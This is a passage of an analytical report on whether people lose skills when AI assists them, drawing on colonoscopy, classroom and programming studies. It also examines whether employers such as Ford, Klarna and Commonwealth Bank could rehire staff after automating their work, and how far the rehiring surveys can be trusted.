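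After the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. Before the introduction, the same doctors had found them in 28.4% of examinations. Comparing only the later examinations would therefore make the AI look helpful. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already become worse.

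### Were the patients different?

The trial randomized the days with and without AI but not the months before and after, so something else may have changed between those periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. However, they sorted patients into only two age groups and did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

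The reason for the visit matters because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. The centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra work could have left doctors tired or rushed.

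The workload objection may be weaker than it appears, because those numbers cover only diagnostic examinations. If these partly replaced screening examinations, the doctors' total workload rose by less. A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Detection rates on days with AI and on days without it were both below the original 28.4%, as would be expected if people from the waiting list had fewer adenomas.

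The fall was also uneven. The table shows unaided examinations in which doctors found an adenoma. The later figures were calculated from the published totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
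| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Perhaps the doctors there had more skill to lose, but a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway. The same pattern appears among the doctors. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain.

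In comments published in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", because it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. They were more cautious a few months later when they answered letters to the journal, describing the study as a way of generating hypotheses and asking for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

### A lost skill or a changed habit

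If the effect is real, ordinary skill decay is a poor explanation. The doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so they never stopped practising. It would be surprising if someone with 27 years of experience forgot how to recognize an adenoma after three months of working this way. (Park and colleagues used the study to calibrate their model, but treated it as 12 weeks of full delegation.)

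The doctors may instead have changed how they watched the screen. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which readers of breast scans missed more when they expected AI support. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may keep waiting when working without it.

Habits of this kind can form within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that could supply the answers, and the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of those three, against 74% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems,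 and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the chatbot's answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, the researchers screened everyone before introducing the chatbot. The gap narrowed to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant.

People don't forget school fractions in 15 minutes, so the participants had presumably become less willing to work the problems out. Those who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the problems, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so that choice may not explain the difference. They also faced no penalty for wrong answers, whereas a doctor treating a patient has much stronger reasons to keep trying.

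Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title, argue that doctors may shift their attention from scanning the picture to tasks the AI does not do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This is sensible while the AI is on, but dangerous if they keep doing it when the AI is off.

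### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, then entirely without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a category that includes adenomas and some other growths.

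*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement closer to the Polish one. A Japanese centre had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and its doctors worked in rooms with and without it.

| Study | Unaided examinations | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 1,443 | On alternating days, over about three months | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
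| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 2,120 | After the clinic removed the AI | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 1,154 | After the clinic removed the AI | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Okumura and colleagues, one centre | 2,356 | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

Neither Norwegian change is statistically significant, and the apparent gain among the less experienced doctors nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both their result and the Polish one could be right, because doctors may search less carefully while AI is part of their regular work and recover once they stop using it.

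The Norwegian trial is a weak test of this idea, though, because the experienced doctors detected no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they were ignoring it, they would not have come to depend on it. The trial was also fairly small, and its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a lasting fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%.

The Japanese result is harder to reconcile with the Polish one, because the Japanese doctors moved between rooms with and without AI for far longer and did not get worse. Those who started with high detection rates kept them, and the others showed no significant change. But the study had only one centre, and doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which might hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team say they found no evidence of deskilling but still advise caution.

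Larger studies of this AI have mostly tested whether it improves detection. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) followed 269 doctors at 42 American veterans' hospitals that received the devices. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at these hospitals and fell slightly at hospitals without the devices. This is good evidence that the devices help doctors find adenomas, but it does not show whether the doctors have become worse at finding them unaided.

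There is very little evidence outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish colonoscopy study.

### People who never learned

The doctors in Poland had learned their trade decades before they began using AI. A trainee who has always worked with AI may do badly without it because they never learned the skill, not because they lost it. If the organization takes the function back, the trainee has to learn the skill for the first time, which takes longer than relearning it.

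The best-known experiment on this took place in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups for mathematics practice. One used textbooks and notes, one also had a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third had a version of that chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. The students had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's material, according to PsyPost's *unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

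Both chatbots raised students' marks during practice. When the researchers took the chatbots away for an exam, students who had used the standard one scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. Bastani and colleagues say these students had used it as a "crutch". The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the effect on learning depended on whether students still had to do the work.

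Professionals can have the same problem when their job requires something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, or even for the finished code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is considerable after little more than half an hour of work. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to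 chance.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Programming experience evidently did not prevent them from learning less about this library. An organization whose experts use AI for every new tool could therefore end up with people who are excellent at the methods of five years ago but don't understand the current ones.

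How people used the AI seems to have mattered here too. Seven programmers asked it only about concepts and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four had it write everything and averaged 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, took the longest and averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and more curious programmers may have chosen the methods that went with higher scores, so the results don't prove that changing methods would have helped.

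Neither experiment followed people for long. Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after the task, and a programmer who kept using Trio for a month might have caught up. *Reply to Henry and East* cites contrary evidence from a retrospective study of trainee endoscopists. In that study, Orzeszko and colleagues found that using AI early in training improved the quality of the trainees' later colonoscopies.

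The early trials of the programming experiment also show how hard it can be to make people work without AI. In the first trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway. In the second, the researchers gave a stricter warning, and about 25% still used it. The researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A manager who orders staff to take back a task may need similar checks, at least while staff can still easily use the AI.

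### How a training pipeline closes unnoticed

Suppose a hospital employs 30 endoscopists and one retires each year. Every replacement has trained with AI assistance and can't search the bowel reliably without it. After five years, 25 of the 30 can still work unaided, and after 15 years only half can. A researcher who tested the veterans every year would find no decline, because none of them has lost the skill.

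If the hospital then had to give up its AI, 15 doctors would have to cover the unaided work while teaching 15 colleagues. Those colleagues would already know how to steer the camera and remove a growth, so they would need only part of the full training. In a job where the AI had done everything, they would need all of it. After 30 years, nobody on the staff would be able to teach them.

Junior jobs can disappear as well. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, points out that the work AI does most easily, simple features and bug fixes, is traditionally done by new graduates. Companies may hire fewer juniors, and those they hire may learn less. These effects multiply, so if a company hires 20% fewer juniors and the share who become capable seniors falls by 30%, it ends up with 56% as many new seniors as before.

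The company may not anticipate this, because its records show work rather than learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes existing skill, which data on AI use show people applying, from the formation of new skill, which the data mostly miss. The paper argues that controlled experiments are too small to settle whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, and that the large datasets don't measure learning. It does not claim that such erosion is already happening.

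Tests without AI can help show whether people who work with it are still learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers who practised on a website that allowed AI. Two programmers could produce equally good work there even if only one was learning. Some went on to international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao's results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it as a substitute for practice. Employers could similarly set a task without AI before each promotion.

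*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which proposed assigning some work to people for the sake of their training, also lists features to consider before delegating a task, including reversibility, or whether anyone can undo the task's effects. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, whereas making a financial trade is not. Most junior work is safe to delegate by this standard, because somebody can correct a bad draft. But the loss of training builds up over thousands of drafts, and correcting them doesn't restore it. An organization would therefore have to judge reversibility for the whole job as well as for each task.

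### Are employers already hiring fewer beginners?

In 2025 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford studied the payroll records of millions of workers in the United States. They reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

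Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back at about the same time as chatbots became popular. The Stanford researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole company, but a company short of money might well stop hiring juniors first, with or without AI. Yale's Budget Lab, also in 2025, found no visible disruption in the American labour market overall. The two results are compatible because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, but the Yale finding is a reason not to generalize from that group to all workers.

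Even if AI caused the entire 13% decline, a profession that used to take on 100 beginners a year would still take on 87. It would have fewer experts in 2045, but they could still teach. What beginners learn on the job may matter more than the drop in their number.

### How long recovery takes

None of these studies measured how long people take to recover their skills after AI is removed, which is the most important missing number for judging whether an organization can take a function back. The Norwegian trial comes closest because it kept measuring the doctors' performance after removing the AI. But it reports one average for all their work afterwards, so a bad first month followed by a full recovery would look much like no loss.

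Measuring recovery month by month would take a far larger study. To detect a change as big as the Polish one with reasonable confidence, researchers need about 820 examinations in each group they compare. The six experienced Norwegian doctors did only 1,045 in the whole period after the AI was removed. The American veterans' hospitals have done more than 35,000 examinations since they received the devices, so they would be big enough for such a study if some of them were willing to switch the AI off for a few months.

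For both students and programmers, the obvious next step is to have those who used AI and those who didn't work without it, and see when their scores meet. A company could largely ignore the quiz result if the programmers who had used AI caught up after a day with the library. If they were still behind after three months, the company would need to plan for that before it removed the AI.

Hospitals could collect some of the evidence without a special trial. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. A clinic that kept such records would notice a decline in its doctors' unaided performance while the AI was still working. If it ever had to switch the AI off for good, the records would also show how many weeks the doctors took to return to their earlier level.

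## Employers that brought people back after replacing them with AI

Some employers have cut jobs because of AI and later hired people to do them again, which the press calls the "AI boomerang". These reversals are direct but weak evidence on whether an organization can take a function back, because employers rarely publish who returned, how long they had been away or how well they then did the work. Ford is the best-known case, and published accounts disagree about what happened there.

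### What Ford did

In June 2026 Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told reporters that the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted, so it had "brought back technical specialists". Charles Poon, the vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had wrongly believed it could feed its design requirements into AI and get a high-quality product. Some journalists simplified this into a story of firing and rehiring. Bradley (2026), for example, wrote in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* that Ford had fired many of its engineers in favour of AI and then rehired them.

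In its announcement of a quality award, Ford (2026) reported hiring "roughly 300 veteran engineers" and did not say that AI had replaced any of them. A spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, that the figure was more than 350. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers* describes many of them as former employees and others as recruits from suppliers, all hired over three years. The Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes the engineers as "hired or promoted". The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes them as "rehired, newly hired, or promoted", despite its headline. Ford probably assembled about 350 specialists over three years, only some of whom had left and come back. Ford has not published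 how many of them were returning employees.

The dates also count against the idea that AI displaced Ford's veteran engineers. Ford began hiring the veterans in about mid-2023. According to MENA TECH, the two AI inspection systems at its Dearborn truck plant date from January and December 2024, too late to have pushed the engineers out. Ford may have had earlier tools for design work, as Poon's remark suggests. But Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the missing expertise to a restructuring in 2019. Naughton (2019), in *Ford to Cut 900 Jobs This Week, 7,000 by August*, reported that the cuts covered about 10% of Ford's salaried staff worldwide. According to The Next Web, Poon was vague about why the veterans had left.

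An engineer who left in 2019 and returned under this programme was away for four to seven years. The recruits from suppliers and other carmakers had presumably never stopped doing similar work. Ford's case is therefore mostly evidence that the car industry had kept a skill Ford had lost.

Ford did not take the work back from AI either. The veterans work alongside more than 1,000 inspection cameras in 33 plants. They run compulsory weekly design reviews, teach younger engineers and help retrain the AI tools. According to The Next Web, Poon said that experienced people had left before anyone could build what they knew into the automated systems. Ford therefore needed the veterans' skill partly to improve its automation.

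Ford's quality did improve. The research company JD Power counts the problems owners report in their first 90 days with a new car. Ford says it rose from 15th among mainstream brands in 2023 to first in 2026 on this measure, and that its score fell from 193 problems per 100 vehicles to 152 in the last year. It is hard to say how much the veterans contributed. JD Power's *Porsche Ranks Highest Overall in Initial Quality* (2026) shows that the whole industry improved sharply that year. Ford had also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations and overhauled its software testing. Its largest gain was in infotainment, where hardware engineers probably made little difference.

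Ford's recall record is less encouraging. By late June 2026, the company had issued 51 recalls that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Many of these vehicles presumably predate the new reviews, so the recalls don't show that the veterans failed. Ford took three years to improve its quality, which is probably much longer than an experienced engineer needs to get back into practice.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Syndio

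Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. About 15 months later, the company was recruiting people again. Bussewitz reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg News that Klarna had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs.

Klarna looked for new agents rather than calling back its old ones. It sought people such as students and rural residents, who could work from home when they chose. It had never stopped employing human agents, so the recruits could learn from people who still did the job. It also kept the chatbot, which later in 2025 it estimated was doing the work of 853 agents. Customers could reach a person more easily, but it is unclear whether service returned to its earlier standard.

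Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed its mind much sooner. In late July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The dispute went to Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August the bank reversed the decision, apologized, and said it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors in its assessment. The 45 employees could stay in their jobs, move to others or leave.

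Less than a month had passed, so the bank had almost no skill to recover. The case is better evidence of who can detect a mistake. The people answering the phones could tell that there was too much work, and they had a union and a tribunal to take the matter to. If the bank had noticed only a year later, it would have had to recruit 45 people because it could no longer simply tell the existing staff to stay.

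Syndio, an American company that sells pay-analysis software, falls between these two. Its chief executive writes in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026) that the company laid off a labour economist with five years' service in May 2026 and rehired him in August, when he applied for a newly opened job. The layoff was part of a reorganization around AI, but she doesn't claim that any system had taken over his work. Several people she had expected to keep also resigned within a few months, after the company gave them more responsibility and sales targets. An employer that cuts ten jobs may therefore lose the skill of thirteen or fourteen people, including three or four it didn't choose to lose.

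### Surveys of workers and employers

Surveys cover far more employers than these cases do, but the companies behind the surveys sell hiring-related products or services. SHL, a British maker of employment tests, paid for the survey with the most striking result. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), the research firm Propeller Insights questioned 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain online. Overall, 16% of respondents, and 19.1% of the Americans, said that an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them back.

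The American figure is not credible if taken literally. The United States has roughly 160 million employed people, so 19.1% would be about 31 million. In 2026, as of early September, employers had attributed 116,175 announced American job cuts to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited in *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026). Announcements miss many cuts, especially at small firms, but they don't miss more than 99% of them, as the 19.1% figure would imply. Some respondents probably counted a change of duties, a lost shift or a freelance contract as replacement, and some may have ticked boxes without much thought.

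The headline of *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) presents SHL's result as nearly 20% of the workers whom AI had replaced, but SHL's percentage is a share of everyone it asked. This error accidentally makes the figure much more believable.

SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 8% of those asked back would not return under any circumstances. This doesn't show that an employer could recover the other 92% of its staff, because only 16% of the sample, about 326 people, had been asked back, and 8% of those is 26. Everyone in the sample also had a job at the time, so the survey left out people who had retired or given up looking for work, who are the hardest to get back. Many of the others had conditions, with 51% wanting a substantial pay rise and 42% wanting written guarantees of job security.

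Three other companies have published figures on employers. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed American hiring managers in July 2026. InternetUA's *Майже кожен п’ятий американець, якого замінив ШІ, отримав пропозицію повернутися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, covers the results. Careerminds, which sells software for planning workforce changes, surveyed human resources leaders in February. Innovative Human Capital describes that survey's method, and CareerMetrics' *AI Layoffs Are Backfiring* gives its findings. Tilo reports a forecast by Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives.

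| Company | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and Britain | 16% said an employer had replaced them with AI and asked them back |
| Robert Half | US hiring managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI | 32% had restored the same or similar jobs |
| Careerminds | 600 human resources leaders who had made layoffs in the past 12 months | Of those who had made cuts because of AI, 33% had restored a quarter to a half of the jobs and 36% more than half |
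| Gartner | Nobody; this is a forecast | Employers will need to rehire 30% of the workers they laid off for AI by 2029 |

Although similar, Robert Half's and Gartner's figures don't confirm each other, because one is a share of employers and the other a share of workers. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) also reports "roughly a third", but from studies that count companies that only regretted the cuts along with those that rehired people. The Careerminds result is about twice as high as Robert Half's, possibly because the two firms surveyed different kinds of manager. Human resources leaders who have recently laid people off may not be typical.

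Colacurcio cites an earlier Robert Half study as showing that three in ten employers had cut jobs after adopting AI and then restored them. The July figure of 32%, however, is a share of only those employers that had made such cuts. If a fifth of all employers had made them, about 6% of all employers would have cut jobs and then restored them.

The Careerminds survey is the only one of the four with figures on how quickly employers rehired. CareerMetrics reports that 52.1% of the rehiring took place within six months of the layoffs. This probably overstates the speed, because the survey recruited people who had made layoffs in the previous year. An employer that cut jobs in November and rehired two years later would have had no rehiring to report in February. Surveying the same employers again in 2028 would give a better estimate.

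All four companies gain if employers believe they cut too soon. SHL's tests assess the human skills it believes employers overlooked. Robert Half earns money when employers fill vacancies. Careerminds recommends in its release that employers map their workers' skills before a layoff, and names its own product for doing so. These interests affect which questions a company asks and which results it puts in the headline, though they don't make the answers false.

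Respondents also may not know whether AI was the real reason for a cut. 4 Corner Resources, a recruitment firm, summarizes a February 2026 Gallup survey in which 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their jobs, while 15% named restructuring. Workers can be wrong about the reason, but so can employers, who may prefer to tell investors about new technology than about weak sales. If AI never did the work, refilling the job is ordinary hiring after a bad forecast, and there is no automated function to take back. Some of the restored jobs in Robert Half's survey may fit this description, since 39% of the managers who had restored them gave rising business demand as a reason.

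Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at SHL, told Bussewitz that companies that have pleased their shareholders by cutting staff tend to reverse course quietly. Public cases therefore probably undercount reversals, while some of the surveys overcount them. Neither measures whether the people who came back did the work as well as before.

### The labour market as a store of skill

Even so, these reversals make it unlikely that most employers permanently lose the ability to perform a function soon after automating it. If dismissed workers lose experience at the rate David and Brachet estimated for paramedics who stayed in their jobs, they still have about three quarters of it after three months, and they should relearn the rest faster than a beginner would learn it. Those who find similar work elsewhere may lose very little. For a year or two, an employer with money to spend can probably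 find enough dismissed workers to take the function back.

How long this lasts depends on what work people do next. Suppose a company closes a call centre, and half of its agents find other jobs in customer service or sales. They still practise part of the old job, and the company could probably tempt many of them back with better pay. If the other half become drivers or carers, they may be harder to get back. The company can also hire agents who never left the trade, as long as enough other employers still employ people to answer the phone.

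General skills are easier to find on the labour market than knowledge of one organization. A new recruit may be excellent with angry customers and still not know which of the company's three billing systems holds the refund. Outside the organization, only its former staff have that knowledge. In Robert Half's survey, the managers who had restored jobs most often blamed a lack of knowledge specific to the organization (40%). Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that employers spend too little time working out what people contribute to a process before they automate it. AccComp's accountants had the same trouble with the tax entries.

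Rehiring from a shared labour market is also easier when few employers need to do it. Suppose an industry has 20 insurers with 100 claims assessors each. If one automates and later wants 50 assessors, it needs to attract less than 3% of the 1,900 who work for its competitors. But if all 20 automate in the same year and later want half their assessors back, they need 1,000 people. If a tenth of the former assessors retire or change trade for good each year, 1,800 are left after one year and 1,181 after five. After seven years only 957 are left, too few to fill the jobs, and they haven't assessed a claim in that time.

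The figure of a tenth is an assumption, and higher pay would bring some people out of retirement. But if half the assessors moved to unrelated work at once, the shortage would begin within the first year. Young people would add little to the pool because the industry would have no junior jobs in which to train them.

Insurers might not all want people back at the same time. If they did, the most likely reason would be a common cause, such as a fault in a system that most of them had bought from the same supplier, or a court ruling that a person must decide each claim. An insurer can't solve the resulting shortage by keeping a list of former employees, because its competitors may have the same people on theirs. If a few insurers kept human assessors, everyone would benefit, but only those few would pay for them.

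### When the AI works well, or there is no time

Most of these employers restored jobs because the AI, or their plan for it, had worked badly, so their cases make recovery look easier than it would be after a success. A poor chatbot draws complaints within weeks, while the people who used to answer the phone are still looking for work. The better a system works, the longer the gap is likely to be before an employer wants the task back. AccComp used its accounting software for seven years, and by the end even the accountants who had stayed were struggling. The cases from 2025 and 2026 include almost no long gaps.

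Some of the reversals may also be temporary. An employer that restored jobs because its 2024 chatbot was too weak may cut them again when it buys a better one, as Klarna's growing use of its own chatbot suggests. People who have lost the same job twice will presumably ask for more money to return, or refuse.

An employer that is unhappy with its AI can usually keep it running while hiring people. Klarna's chatbot kept answering customers, and Ford kept building cars. Hiring is much less useful if the system has failed or a government has ordered everyone to switch it off within days, because recruits take time to start. Suppose a hospital needs 20 people to read scans without AI, and 200 qualified people live nearby. If each needs two weeks to agree terms, a month to leave another job and a week to learn the hospital's systems, the first would start work after about seven weeks. Former staff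 on paid standby contracts could start the next morning, but the hospital would have to sign those contracts while the AI was still working.
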